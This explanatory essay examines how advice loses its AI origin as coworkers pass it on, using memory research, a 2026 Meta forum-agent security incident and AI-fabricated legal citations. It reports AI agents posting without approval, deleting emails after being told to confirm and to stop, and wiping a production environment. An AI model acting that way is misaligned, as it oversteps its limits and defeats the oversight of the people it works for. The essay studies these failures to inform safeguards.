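# How AI-generated advice loses its origin as it passes between coworkers

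## How people keep track of where information came from

People at work often ask an AI system a question and pass the answer to colleagues who never saw the exchange. The advice can stay in use after everyone has forgotten that an AI produced it. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists studied how people keep track of where information came from, and their distinctions also apply to advice from an AI.

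Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent (a program that can look things up and carry out tasks) how long a service should wait for a database before giving up. The agent recommends thirty seconds and briefly explains why. The engineer pastes the answer into the team's channel. Two weeks later, a colleague who read the post says in a planning meeting that the timeout should be thirty seconds, and somebody changes the setting.

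The *origin* of a piece of information is the person or system that first produced it. A *relay* is one act of passing information on, by a person or an AI agent. In the example, the origin is the AI agent, and the two relays are the engineer's post and the colleague's remark in the meeting.

Whoever changes the setting may not consider that it came from an AI, for reasons that can arise at different points as the advice is passed along. If the engineer wrote "the agent suggests thirty seconds" and the colleague has since forgotten this, it is a *forgotten origin*. If the engineer pasted only the answer, the colleague never knew the source, and it is an *omitted origin*. If everyone in the meeting knows that the number came from an AI but gives that no weight, it is an *ignored origin*. A note stored next to the advice would help the colleague who forgot. It would help with an omitted origin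 only if some tool or rule produced the note when the engineer would not, and it would do little for people who already know and do not care.

A colleague who has forgotten that advice came from an AI will not mention the AI when passing the advice on, so listeners aren't told where it originated. People who remember the whole chain of sources may still leave out a source when they repeat the information, as when "a friend of a friend" becomes "a friend" (*source shortening*).

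Readers cannot reliably tell from the wording alone whether advice came from an AI. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on whether people can tell AI-made content from human work. Only two of the 24 accuracy estimates for text were statistically above 50%, the rate expected from guessing. In one study, 45 licensed psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell an AI's advice on mental-health questions from an expert's. A warning may help. In a very small study of text conversations, women who had heard that their partner might be a chatbot judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not. Experience also seems to help. Earlier research summarised in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) found that training raises accuracy only to about 55%, but that people who write with language models every day identify AI-written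 non-fiction well and can point to the cues they used. Many engineers probably belong to that group, but two lines about a timeout give them much less text to judge than a chapter would.

People who know where information came from may not use that knowledge when they judge it, either. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) reports that participants' ability to identify a text as AI-made appeared to be independent of how credible they found it. Older research on news suggests that readers also consider who passed the information on. In an experiment with 231 people, *Source cues in online news* (2011), readers who cared about a story weighed both the outlet that delivered it and the more distant source behind it, while less involved readers relied mainly on the outlet that delivered it. The Media Insight Project, a collaboration of news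 and research organisations, similarly found that who had shared an article mattered more to readers than who had published it, according to GovTech. If meetings work the same way, people with no particular stake in the timeout will judge the advice by the colleague who is speaking.

### Item memory and source memory

People can remember a piece of information but forget where they got it. *Item memory* is remembering that one has met the information before, while *source memory* is remembering where, when or from whom one got it. *A comparison of item and source forgetting* (Bornstein and LeCompte, 1995) gives the example of somebody who knows that the African National Congress won South Africa's first open election, but not whether they learned it from television, radio, a newspaper or a friend.

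People usually remember information better than they remember its source. It is less clear whether they also forget the source faster. Brown and Halliday had members of a group take turns naming things in a category, such as fruits, and later say which answers were their own. Source errors outnumbered item errors by 2.3 to 1 immediately afterward and by 3.2 to 1 a week later, which suggested that memory for sources fades faster. Bornstein and LeCompte objected that a single test had measured both kinds of memory. They played 80 words to 48 students, half in a male voice and half in a female one, and tested memory for the words and the voices separately, at once and after half an hour, two days and a week. The students remembered the voices less well overall, but both kinds of memory declined at the same rate. These results suggest that people have trouble with sources mainly because their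 memory for them is weak from the start.

People may forget even a conspicuous source label. Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020), in *Source memory for advertisements*, showed 122 students 80 claims about invented brands. Each claim appeared under either "Advertisement" on red or "Foundation for Brand Testing", a fictitious independent institute, on blue. The students rated how credible each claim was, given its content and source, and then spent about ten minutes memorising digits. In a surprise test, they had to pick out the old claims from among 80 new ones and say which label each had carried.

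Some correct answers in such a test are lucky guesses, so Bell and colleagues used a model that separates memory from guessing. Let $D$ be the probability that a student recognises an old claim, and $d$ the probability that a student who recognises it also remembers its label. Let $b$ be the probability of guessing that an unrecognised claim is old, and $a$ the probability of guessing "advertisement" when the label is gone from memory. The probability of correctly calling an advertisement an advertisement is then

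$$P = D\,d + D(1-d)\,a + (1-D)\,b\,a.$$

Only the term $D\,d$ represents real memory of the label. The students recognised claims well, with $D$ at .77 for plausible claims and .83 for implausible ones, but their source memory was poor, with $d$ between .02 and .37. For plausible advertisements $d$ was .32, so the students both recognised the claim and remembered its label only about a quarter of the time (.77 × .32 ≈ .25).

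When students had to guess the source of a claim, they attributed dubious claims to advertisers and sensible ones to the institute, although Bell and colleagues had assigned the labels at random. Students trusted the institute's claims more than the advertisers' when they first read them, but more than half of that gap had closed ten minutes later. Forgetting a message's source is one proposed explanation of the *sleeper effect*, in which a message that people discounted at first becomes more influential over time. Extrapolating from students and snack brands to coworkers, a colleague who forgets where a sensible remark about timeouts came from will tend to attribute it to a sensible person. The better an AI's answer sounds, the less likely anyone is to guess that it came from a source they distrust.

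### The source monitoring framework

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) gives the standard account of how people judge where a memory came from. Johnson and colleagues call these judgments *source monitoring*. Their central idea is that people have to work out the source of a memory because the memory does not normally include a record of it.

When people encounter information, they take in features of the occasion along with the content, such as sights, sounds, the place and time, and their feelings and thoughts. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also called *Source Monitoring*, explain that distraction at this stage leads to errors later because it leaves the features that identify a source poorly bound to the rest of the memory.

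People may also forget a source they see no need to remember. In *Rapid source forgetting across modalities*, Delooze, Guitard and colleagues (2024) repeatedly showed people a colour word and a coloured square, one after the other, and asked only whether the two matched. Then, without warning, they asked what colour the square had been. Many participants could not reliably say, even though they had used that information about a second earlier. In the earlier experiment that this study repeated, people who answered wrongly tended to give the colour the word named, so they had remembered the colours but not which came from the word and which from the square. A "source" in these experiments is only a word or a square, which is very different from the author of a message. Still, a colleague who skims a channel for the right timeout has just as little reason to note who worked it out.

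When something later brings the content back to mind, some of the features come back with it, and the person compares them with what memories from different sources are usually like. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of somebody who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and who may conclude that it was on the radio. Memories of things one saw or heard tend to have more perceptual detail than memories of one's own ideas, which tend to have more traces of mental effort, such as having thought a plan through.

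People make most of these judgments quickly, but they look for further evidence when a mistake would have consequences for them. Johnson and Mitchell describe someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that day. When a memory has few details and people don't look further, they rely on how familiar the content feels and which source would plausibly have said it, as the students did with the advertisements. The same process produces both correct and mistaken attributions, and Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Memory Gap* that people's confidence in their attributions is only weakly related to accuracy.

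Memories may carry at least crude tags. *Dissociable effects of schema congruency on item recognition and source memory* describes an experiment in which people had to recall whether an object had appeared in an expected or a surprising setting. They often recognised the object but forgot that its setting had been expected. One explanation in the paper is that people tag the memory as "expected" or "surprising", and that the "expected" tag is harder to recall. If something similar holds for who said what, people would be most likely to forget that an answer came from AI in a team where everybody uses it.

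### Why people credit an AI's answer to someone else

The colleague in the example saw the engineer's name and picture, in the usual font and the usual channel. All of these details belong to the relay. Unless the post mentioned the agent and the colleague took that in, even a colleague who remembered the post perfectly would credit the engineer. It may also be unclear which source is the right one. *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance* gives the example of a weather report, where someone might expect rain because of the map, the presenter's words or their own inference. Similarly, the engineer and the agent are both, in a sense, sources of the figure of thirty seconds.

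Lindsay, Johnson and Kwon (1991), in *Developmental changes in memory source monitoring*, found that people confuse memories from similar sources more often than memories from dissimilar ones. The framework explains this, since features that two sources share don't help people tell them apart. In a second experiment by Bornstein and LeCompte, 66 students heard some words, read others and completed the rest from fragments. They were better at telling the words they had completed from those they had heard or read than at telling heard words from read ones. This suggests that the colleague, who has to separate two outside sources, has a harder task than the engineer, who has to separate "I worked this out" from "the agent told me".

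The engineer's advantage can shrink, though. Zindulka and colleagues point out that a chatbot's suggestions fit the task at hand, and that the user can immediately edit them in the same document as their own words. They cite earlier studies of code repositories, which found that people who write code for their own use often mistook copied snippets for their own work.

Psychologists disagree about why people confuse memories of outside input with memories of their own thinking. In mental imagery experiments, people more easily mistake an imagined picture for a seen one when it was easy to imagine. The older explanation is that easy imagining leaves no memory of effort. Krefeld-Schwalb, Ellis and Oswald (2015) tested this in *Source Memory for Mental Imagery* with 234 students and half-hidden pictures of birds, butterflies, insects and leaves. Using a model, they attributed the confusion to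 how people decided at the test and to misleading cues there, rather than to weaker storage. The cause matters in practice because asking people to stop and think could recover some origins if they stored the information but decided badly. If they never stored it, they would need a written record.

Fluency, the ease with which people process something, may also make them lose track of where information came from. Language models write smoothly about nearly everything, and Zindulka and colleagues expect this to cause confusion for two reasons. Uniform text has few features that distinguish one contributor from another, and people tend to take ease of reading as a sign that they wrote the text themselves. Huang and Shanks (2021), in *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, give some reason for caution about the claim that ease of reading misleads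 people. Their participants identified words that gradually became clear on a screen, and faster identification was associated with correct memory for the source. Recognising a single word quickly is different from reading a well-written paragraph easily, so both positions can be right, but the argument from uniformity is stronger than the argument from ease.

### Why the origin matters to a coworker

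Whoever is about to change the timeout has to decide how much to trust the number. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports that people often say they read AI-generated text more critically, expecting errors and watching for invented facts, whereas they may trust, or hesitate to change, text they know a person wrote. A colleague who thinks the AI's answer came from the engineer may therefore skip a check they would otherwise have made. The AI's answer isn't necessarily worse, since the agent may well know more about databases than anyone on the team, but it needs a different check. The colleague would want to know whether an engineer had tried the recommendation on this service, or, if it came from an agent, what information the agent had about the service when it answered.

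The origin also affects how strongly agreement supports a claim. If the engineer and the colleague both say thirty seconds, others in the meeting hear two people agree, though both are repeating a single answer from one agent.

Someone who wants the reasoning behind the number will ask the colleague, who can only point to the post. The engineer may be able to find the original conversation and see what the question was, whether the agent attached conditions, and whether it checked the team's configuration or gave a general rule. But someone who believes the engineer worked out the number will ask for an explanation that the engineer may never have had.

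If the thirty-second setting turns out to be wrong, somebody has to warn the people who read the post and anyone else who may have gotten the same answer by asking the same agent a similar question. A team that thinks the engineer made the mistake will correct the engineer but not warn the agent's other users.

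## An AI agent's answer on a Meta forum, March 2026

In March 2026, an employee at Meta followed technical advice that an AI agent had posted on an internal forum. For about two hours afterward, engineers could see company and user data that they were not authorized to access. According to Meta, the employee knew that the advice came from an AI.

### What happened

The Information, a technology news site, first reported the story, using internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on the forum, and a software engineer asked an AI agent to analyse it. The agent was an in-house tool similar to OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks for its user, such as sorting email. The agent analysed the question, then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to Techzine, the engineer had wanted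 help writing a reply, but the agent posted one without first providing a draft.

The advice was wrong, and the employee who had asked the question followed it. This gave engineers access to systems that should have been closed to them, through what Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* calls a domino effect. Most accounts put the exposure at just under two hours, though ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that it lasted longer. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, the second-highest level on its scale for security incidents.

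Engadget reported that Meta's internal report mentioned issues behind the breach other than the bad advice, without specifying them. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) reports that an employee also said other security problems had made the incident more severe.

Meta confirmed the incident to The Information, and a spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, gave The Verge a fuller account, which Landymore quotes at length in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. Clayton said the employee was "fully aware that they were communicating with an automated bot", citing a disclaimer in the footer and the employee's reply in the thread. The agent had only answered a question, Clayton said, and the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had "known better, or did other checks".

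Meta also told several outlets, including The Guardian, that "no user data was mishandled". That claim is about what people did with the data, so it could be true even if many people were able to see it. According to Engadget, a source said there was no sign that anyone had used the access or made the data public. Engadget added that this may have been luck.

### Where the accounts conflict

According to Meta, a person made the change that exposed the data. Some later write-ups say or imply that the agent did. Gadget Review's *Meta’s AI Agent Triggers Security Breach in Hours-Long Incident* describes the agent's response as granting the access itself. It also describes the agent as noticing the forum question on its own, omitting the engineer who asked for the analysis. In ComplexDiscovery's *When the Agent Goes Off-Script*, an article written with AI assistance, a single engineer both posts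 the question and consults the agent, and the content of the agent's post opens access to the data. PointGuard AI's *Meta’s AI Agent Misfire Spills Data Across the Workforce*, a security vendor's page, warns that agents can bypass safeguards but accepts that this one changed nothing itself.

VentureBeat treats the incident as a case of the "confused deputy", a program that uses its valid permissions for something it shouldn't. But it concedes that nobody has publicly explained the exposure in forensic detail.

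Meta has an interest in blaming an employee's judgment rather than its own software, but its version fits the reporting based on the internal documents, in which the employee acts on the agent's advice and the exposure follows. ComplexDiscovery gives a different version, for which it cites The Information's story and summaries of it. Unless better evidence appears, it is reasonable to accept that the agent only posted the advice.

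The confusion may have started with the original story's opening sentence, in which the agent triggers the alert by "taking action without approval that led to the exposure". The unapproved action was posting an answer, but somebody who read only that sentence could easily conclude that the agent had changed the permissions. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, a summary in the intergovernmental organisation's incident monitor, has the same ambiguity. It is labelled as AI-generated, and the accompanying explanation changes a tool "similar to OpenClaw" to "Meta's OpenClaw". Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, describes a routine query to an agent whose proposed steps exposed the data, but doesn't mention a forum in the opening summary. These retellings drop people and steps, much as in source shortening.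 AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* keeps the essential sequence, in which an agent posts inaccurate advice and an employee follows it.

Whether the agent or an employee opened the data affects what a company should fix. If the agent opened it, Meta could have prevented the incident by giving the agent fewer permissions. If an employee opened it on the agent's advice, an agent that could only post on the forum could have caused the same harm. Nik Kairinos, the head of an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent needed only a person who trusted its output, not privileged access.

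### Did the employee ignore the origin?

By Meta's account, the employee ignored the answer's origin. The footer disclosed that the answer was automated, so nobody had omitted its origin, and the employee's reply showed that they knew this, so they probably hadn't forgotten it. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* also notes that the post carried an AI label.

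However, the evidence is weaker than Meta's confident wording suggests. Clayton referred first to "the employee interacting with the system" and then to the engineer who acted on the answer. These are probably the same person, since the employee had replied in the thread. But two people dealt with the agent that day, and the engineer who had started it obviously knew what it was. If Clayton meant that engineer, the statement is not evidence of what the person who changed the settings knew. Clayton also did not say whether the reply came before or after the change. If it came after, it does not show that the employee knew the answer came from an AI when making the change.

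An employee who knew from the start that an AI wrote the answer may have thought about that and decided the agent was reliable, perhaps because its earlier answers had worked. A reminder of the answer's origin might help someone who hadn't considered it, but someone who had, and trusted the agent anyway, would need to know how often it gets this kind of question wrong.

The forum may have made the answer more credible. The employee had asked colleagues for help, and the answer appeared where colleagues' answers normally appear. Other engineers could have corrected it, so their silence may have looked like agreement, even if none of them had read it. The employee might also have trusted the answer more if they knew the second engineer was involved and assumed that engineer had read it before it was posted. That would depend partly on whether the post appeared under the engineer's name or the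 agent's, which Clayton's statement does not specify.

None of this is established, and the 2011 experiment on online news gives some reason to doubt it. Involved readers in that experiment did consider the more distant source, and the employee, having asked the question, presumably cared about the answer. Meta could ask the employee why the answer seemed safe to follow. A researcher could also give engineers the same flawed answer in a private chat with an agent and in a forum thread, and compare how many act on it.

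### Could a human have given the same bad advice?

Meta also said in its defense that a human could have given the same bad advice. This is true, and engineers gave each other wrong answers on forums long before language models existed, which is a good reason not to treat the incident as entirely new. If one wrong answer can expose user data for two hours, the company has a problem whether a person or an AI wrote it.

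But the defence leaves out how the answer reached the forum. When engineers answer a colleague's question, they have at least decided that the answer is good enough to post. They may have tried it first, or may add that they are unsure. Here nobody made that decision, because the engineer had asked for an analysis and had not approved a reply. The first person who could stop the advice was the employee who had needed to ask for it.

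A human author can also answer follow-up questions about where the advice came from and whether it worked on a similar system. The employee could have asked the agent these questions, but its answers would have come from the same model that made the mistake. The engineer could have explained only what the agent had been asked to do.

Meta's comparison of the agent with a human colleague also fits poorly with its emphasis on the disclaimer. Knowing that a bot wrote the advice matters little unless such advice needs more checking than a colleague's, and if it does, the comparison is less of an excuse. Meta could reply that employees should check all advice before changing who can see sensitive data. That is sensible, but it makes the disclaimer irrelevant, and the question becomes whether the company had a check in place.

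Without knowing what the advice was, it is hard to say how likely a human would have been to make this mistake. Landymore calls it partly a hallucination, meaning that the model made something up. It could equally have been sound general advice that was wrong for Meta's systems, a mistake a knowledgeable newcomer might also make.

### Approval before an agent posts

After the breach, the engineer involved asked for agents to get their user's approval before posting anything, and for clearer labels on AI answers in internal forums, according to a short newsletter item, *Meta’s rogue AI agent triggered a two-hour security breach* (Drecksler, 2026).

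Telling the agent to ask first is not enough. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had OpenClaw suggest which of her emails to delete or archive, and told it to confirm before acting. It started deleting them without confirming, and continued after she sent commands from her phone telling it to stop. ComplexDiscovery reports that it deleted more than 200 messages, and attributes the failure to the limit on how much text a model can process at once. When Yue's large inbox exceeded that limit, the software compressed the earlier part of the session and lost her instruction. The agent had worked when she tried it earlier on a smaller inbox.

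A more dependable approach is to have ordinary software hold the action until a person approves it. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, documents such a feature for agents built on its Bedrock service. The agent pauses before it runs a particular function and sends the application the function's name and the values it would use. The application can then ask the user to approve or reject the action. On a forum like Meta's, the function would be "post a reply" and the values would be the thread and the text. The agent could not post without approval, even if it lost all its instructions.

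Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published less than five months before the incident, already covered when agents need approval, but it addressed a different danger. It deals with prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in text that an agent will read. Under the wording reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two*, an agent requires supervision, such as human approval, if it needs to be able to do all three of these things in one session: process inputs that may be untrustworthy, reach sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally.

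The forum agent may well have fallen outside this rule. A coworker's question is not an obviously untrustworthy input, and posting on an internal forum may not count as communicating externally. The rule is about what an attacker could make an agent do, but the harm at Meta came from an honest question and what a reader did with the answer.

Requiring approval would have given the engineer a chance to read the answer, but the engineer might not have recognised the mistake. People often ask an agent about things they don't know, and it is easy to approve a plausible answer to somebody else's question. Approval could also make the origin harder to see. If the engineer had approved the text and it had gone up under the engineer's name without the footer, the employee would have had less reason to be suspicious. An approved post should therefore keep its AI label and state what the approver checked.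 "An agent wrote this and nobody has tested it" would be more useful to a reader than "An agent wrote this".

Clearer labels alone would probably have made little difference here if the employee already knew what the label disclosed. Experiments have directly tested how much AI labels change what readers believe.

### A check before access settings change

The other remedy is a later check, made just before somebody changes who can see sensitive data. A second engineer could review the change, or a program could list everyone who would gain access and block the change if any of them lacked permission. Either check would have worked whether the advice came from an agent, a colleague or an old manual, and even if people had forgotten, omitted or ignored its origin.

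Much of the security advice that followed the incident is about controlling agents. ComplexDiscovery recommends that companies keep an inventory of their agents, give them short-lived credentials and require approval for their sensitive actions. These precautions are reasonable, especially for agents that change systems directly. Information Age's *Meta, AWS blame human error after AI agents go rogue* reports that Amazon's coding agent Kiro did so in December 2025, when it deleted and rebuilt a production environment. But if Meta's account of its own incident is right, these precautions would not have stopped an employee from using their own permissions to follow bad advice.

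A human reviewer would need to look at the effect of the change rather than the reasons for it. A reviewer who found a well-written answer recommending the change in the forum thread could approve it for the same reason the employee made it. An automatic list of who gains access avoids this problem because the program that produces it doesn't use the advice. The check would delay changes, which engineers will resent when the changes are routine, so a company would have to reserve it for settings that protect sensitive data.

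Meta may already have had a check of this kind that failed, which could be one of the unspecified issues in its internal report. ComplexDiscovery notes that the company has not disclosed what it changed afterward. The case for a check on access settings is stronger than the case for approval before posting, because approval depends on the engineer spotting the mistake. Approval is still worth having because many forum answers lead to no change in settings, so the later check would never cover them.

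## AI-drafted legal research passed between lawyers and within judges' chambers

At Meta, the employee apparently saw a label marking the answer as AI-written. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance case, nobody told the lawyers writing a brief that some of its citations came from AI tools. Their co-counsel filed the brief in April 2025, citing cases that do not exist. The lawyers then had to explain under oath who had sent what to whom, so the record of each handoff is unusually complete.

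### Lacey v. State Farm

Jacquelyn Lacey was suing State Farm, which wanted to withhold internal documents from her as legally privileged. The court gave this dispute to Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge acting as special master, meaning he handled part of the case on the judge's behalf. On April 7, he asked both sides for a further brief. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) later put his sanctions order on its docket, along with the lawyers' sworn declarations.

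Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Lacey. Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was busy preparing for a trial, so he wrote an outline instead of a full draft. He used CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI tool, both made for lawyers, and briefly Google's Gemini. He emailed the outline to a partner and an associate at K&L Gates on April 9 and sent it again the next day, without mentioning that he had used AI.

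The associate turned the outline into a brief. He found more cases on Westlaw, a legal database, and checked that each was valid and supported his point. He did not check the cases from the outline. He had once worked at Copeland's firm, knew its standards, and believed someone there had already checked those cases. The K&L Gates partner, who also trusted Copeland, commented on the draft without looking up its citations. On April 13 Copeland said his firm would finalise and file the brief. The partner presumed this would include a citation check, while Copeland assumed the people drafting the brief had done one.

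Each firm repeated this reasoning when Wilner threatened sanctions. K&L Gates said it had no reason to doubt citations from trusted co-counsel. Ellis George pointed out that Copeland had described his notes as "not intended to be a guide". Copeland had warned his colleagues that the outline was rough, but a rough outline from an experienced lawyer usually has gaps in the argument rather than invented cases.

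Wilner received the brief around noon on April 14. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong. A few had only the wrong page number, but several quotations were invented and at least two of the cases did not exist. Wilner wrote that he had been "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities and had looked them up to learn more. He could not find a long quotation in the decision cited for it, or any case called *Booth v. Allstate*. He wrote that he had nearly included false material in a judicial order.

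The lawyers argued that their brief had not misstated the law, since real cases supported the same principles. Wilner called this "a pretty weak no-harm, no-foul defense". Still, their argument helps explain why the false citations were convincing, because an expert has little reason to suspect a made-up case that agrees with settled law.

At about four o'clock that afternoon, Wilner emailed the lawyers about the two citations he could not verify. Copeland sent his colleagues replacements, the associate confirmed them, and by about six Wilner had a revised brief. One replacement still had the wrong page number, and about half a dozen of the other AI errors remained. The associate's covering email said the two citations had been "inadvertently included". Copeland disclosed how he had made the outline only after Wilner ordered the lawyers to explain themselves and asked directly about AI.

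Wilner found that the lawyers' conduct, taken together, was tantamount to bad faith. He refused to consider the brief and denied Lacey the relief she had sought in the dispute over the documents, although the mistake was not hers. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, with $26,100 covering his own fees and $5,000 going toward the other side's legal costs. Lacey did not have to pay anything. He accepted the individual lawyers' apologies and did not penalise them.

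Nobody told the K&L Gates lawyers that the research came from AI, so for them the origin was omitted rather than forgotten or ignored, although Wilner noted that they also never asked. Copeland first ignored the origin and then omitted it. He knew which tools he had used and had read the California State Bar's guidance on the risks of generative AI, but he passed on the citations without checking them or saying that they came from AI.

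### Two judges' chambers

AI-generated errors also got into rulings by two federal judges in the summer of 2025. Both judges withdrew the rulings. In October, Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked them whether AI had been involved. They answered in letters to the federal courts' administrative office, which forwarded the letters to Grassley.

In New Jersey, a law student working as an intern for Judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT for legal research on an opinion in a securities case. Neals (2025) wrote that the intern did so "without authorization, without disclosure". An early draft went onto the public docket by mistake on June 30, before the usual rounds of review, and Neals withdrew it after a defence lawyer pointed out errors in a letter of July 22. He had already banned generative AI for research and drafting, but had only told his staff in person.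 He has since put the ban in writing and strengthened his review procedure.

In Mississippi, a law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft a temporary restraining order. Wingate (2025) explained that an early draft was docketed on July 20 without review. He replaced it three days later, after the defendants asked him to clarify it. In an order of August 1, he described the mistakes as "clerical", a term that does not indicate AI use. He now has a second law clerk review every draft before he sees it, and final drafts come with printed copies of all cited cases, but he did not announce a ban on AI.

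In Neals's case, the draft's origin was clearly omitted, since the intern did not disclose using ChatGPT. The same may be true in Wingate's case, but he does not say whether the clerk had told him about Perplexity. Both judges are right to mainly blame the missing review, because a note about AI at the top of either draft would have helped only if whoever posted the draft had read it.

Neals's ban drew criticism from other judges and law professors, who thought courts had more to gain from embracing the technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). The ban also has a practical weakness, because anyone who breaks it has a reason to keep quiet about it. The intern had already broken two bans, one from the judge and one from the law school. A written rule does at least prevent staff from claiming they didn't know about it.

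The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) takes a looser approach. It sent interim guidance to all federal courts on July 31, after both errors. The guidance recommends that staff independently verify everything an AI produces, but leaves them to consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom.

Disclosure is also difficult because ordinary legal software now includes AI. Neals distinguishes generative AI used for drafting from research tools in which some AI is unavoidable, and both judges mention that their citation-checking software contains it. In *Lacey*, the associate's reliable cases came from Westlaw, and one of the tools behind Copeland's outline was Westlaw's AI. If Copeland had told his colleagues that he found the cases "on Westlaw", the statement could have been partly true and would have reassured them. To inform them properly, he would have had to say that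 an AI had suggested the cases and that he had not read them.

### The duty to check, whatever the origin

A serious objection to putting much weight on disclosure in these cases is that lawyers have to check their citations whoever found them. If K&L Gates had checked the citations in Copeland's outline, it would not have mattered how he made it. Wilner exposed the false citations by looking them up, before he knew that AI was involved.

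Federal and state courts have mostly held lawyers responsible for what they sign. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a filing to a court certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) reports that a California appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $7,500 over a brief with invented quotations, and held him responsible for its contents whether or not he had used AI.

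The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), applied the duty to a whole team. Sandeep Seth, a patent lawyer with over thirty years' experience, had used ChatGPT on a brief while two close relatives were dying. In one request, he asked it to act as a judge and write an order in his client's favour, with supporting case law. He did not tell his co-counsel that he had used ChatGPT. Five lawyers signed the brief without checking the citations, and two of them had not read it.

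Judge Robinson ruled that all five lawyers had broken Rule 11, because a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to check, and not knowing about the AI was no excuse. She fined Seth $5,000 and removed him from the case. She fined the two lawyers who had not read the brief $3,000 each. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports a $1,000 fine for the local counsel, the Kansas lawyer who filed the brief for his out-of-state colleagues. Robinson did not fine the junior associate, whose superiors had asked him only for minor edits to a senior lawyer's work.

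A week earlier, Judge Kearney (2026), in *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSPOT.COM Inc*, had rejected the same excuse in Pennsylvania. A newly hired law clerk at a New York firm did research with AI tools without saying so. Her employer put the results in a motion, and a local lawyer signed and filed it without reading the cases. The New York lawyer said the clerk had used AI "unbeknownst to the firm". Kearney replied that the lawyer had a duty to know, which she could have met by reviewing the motion before signing it. He ordered her to pay $4,000 and did not fine the local lawyer.

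These rulings settle who is responsible, but not whether disclosing the use of AI would have helped prevent the errors. The duty to check existed in every case, and experienced lawyers neglected it. They might have behaved differently if they had known about the AI.

### What disclosure could have changed

People decide what to check partly by who gave it to them. The K&L Gates associate verified every case he had found himself and none of Copeland's. In a California case that Kearney summarises, a firm normally checked sections written by other firms, but didn't check the work of a co-counsel it had known for a long time, who had used ChatGPT without telling the firm. The judge fined her $3,000 and the firm's side, which had signed the brief, $10,000. If these lawyers had known that the citations came from an AI, their trust in a colleague would have been a much weaker reason to skip the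 check.

The origin also affects which kind of check is likely to work. The local counsel in Kansas had noticed an incomplete citation in an earlier filing, found the original case and fixed it. When he read the whole of this brief, nothing caught his attention. Looking for visible flaws is a sensible way to catch a colleague's slips, but ChatGPT's invented citations came complete with names, dates and page numbers. Someone who knows that an AI supplied a citation has a reason to look it up even if it seems perfect.

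Disclosure might have helped most after Wilner's email. By then the K&L Gates partner knew that two citations were bad, but he thought the cause was probably the formatting and filing trouble that Copeland's firm was having that day, so he saw no need to review the rest. If he had known that the outline came partly from AI tools, he would have had reason to suspect every citation in it. The second brief, which Wilner thought was perhaps the worst part of the affair, might not have been filed in that state. The partner gave this account in his own defense, but it fits what the lawyers did that afternoon, when they replaced only the two citations Wilner had named.

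Knowing that AI was used does not always lead people to check, however. Copeland and Seth knew they had used it. In the Pennsylvania case, opposing counsel pointed out a false quotation on the same day that the New York firm caught its law clerk using AI in two other cases. A week later, the firm filed another brief without rechecking the first. The lawyer explained that, under time pressure, they "did not put the pieces together".

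The lawyer had also asked the clerk to double-check the citations before filing, and the clerk assured her that they had been checked. When the judge demanded an explanation, the clerk produced a spreadsheet justifying each case, and at least two AI detectors rated the justifications as entirely AI-generated. If the detectors were right, the lawyer was relying on AI-generated justifications for AI-generated citations. Disclosing the use of AI at the start could have prevented this by showing her that somebody else needed to look up the cases.

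Bans on AI are a poor substitute for disclosure or checking, because they don't bind the people outside a firm who send it work. K&L Gates blocked untrained lawyers from using AI tools, and the Texas firm in the Kansas case banned AI platforms altogether. Even so, a K&L Gates associate drafted a brief that included AI research from co-counsel, and the Texas firm's lawyers signed another such brief. The firm in the California case over ChatGPT told reporters that outside co-counsel had not followed its AI protocols, according to the ABA Journal's *Plaintiffs firm fined for filing 'hallucinated' material in OnlyFans case*. Robinson told the Texas firm that a ban without training, enforcement or verification was not enough. She also rejected Seth's promise never to use AI to find cases again, and required him to set up a procedure for checking citations.

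### Sending the evidence with the draft

Some of the lawyers and judges now guard against invented cases by collecting copies of the sources cited. Wingate's staff attach every cited case to the final draft. The local lawyer in Pennsylvania now gets filings from the New York firm at least 48 hours before the deadline, together with all the decisions and statutes they cite. Whoever collects the copies would discover an invented case because there would be no real copy to attach, so the check doesn't depend on colleagues disclosing their use of AI or trusting each other's work.

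The early deadline matters too. The Kansas local counsel received the drafts on the day they were due. In Delaware, a magistrate judge found three lawyers at fault for AI-generated citations but did not fine the one who had received the brief at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

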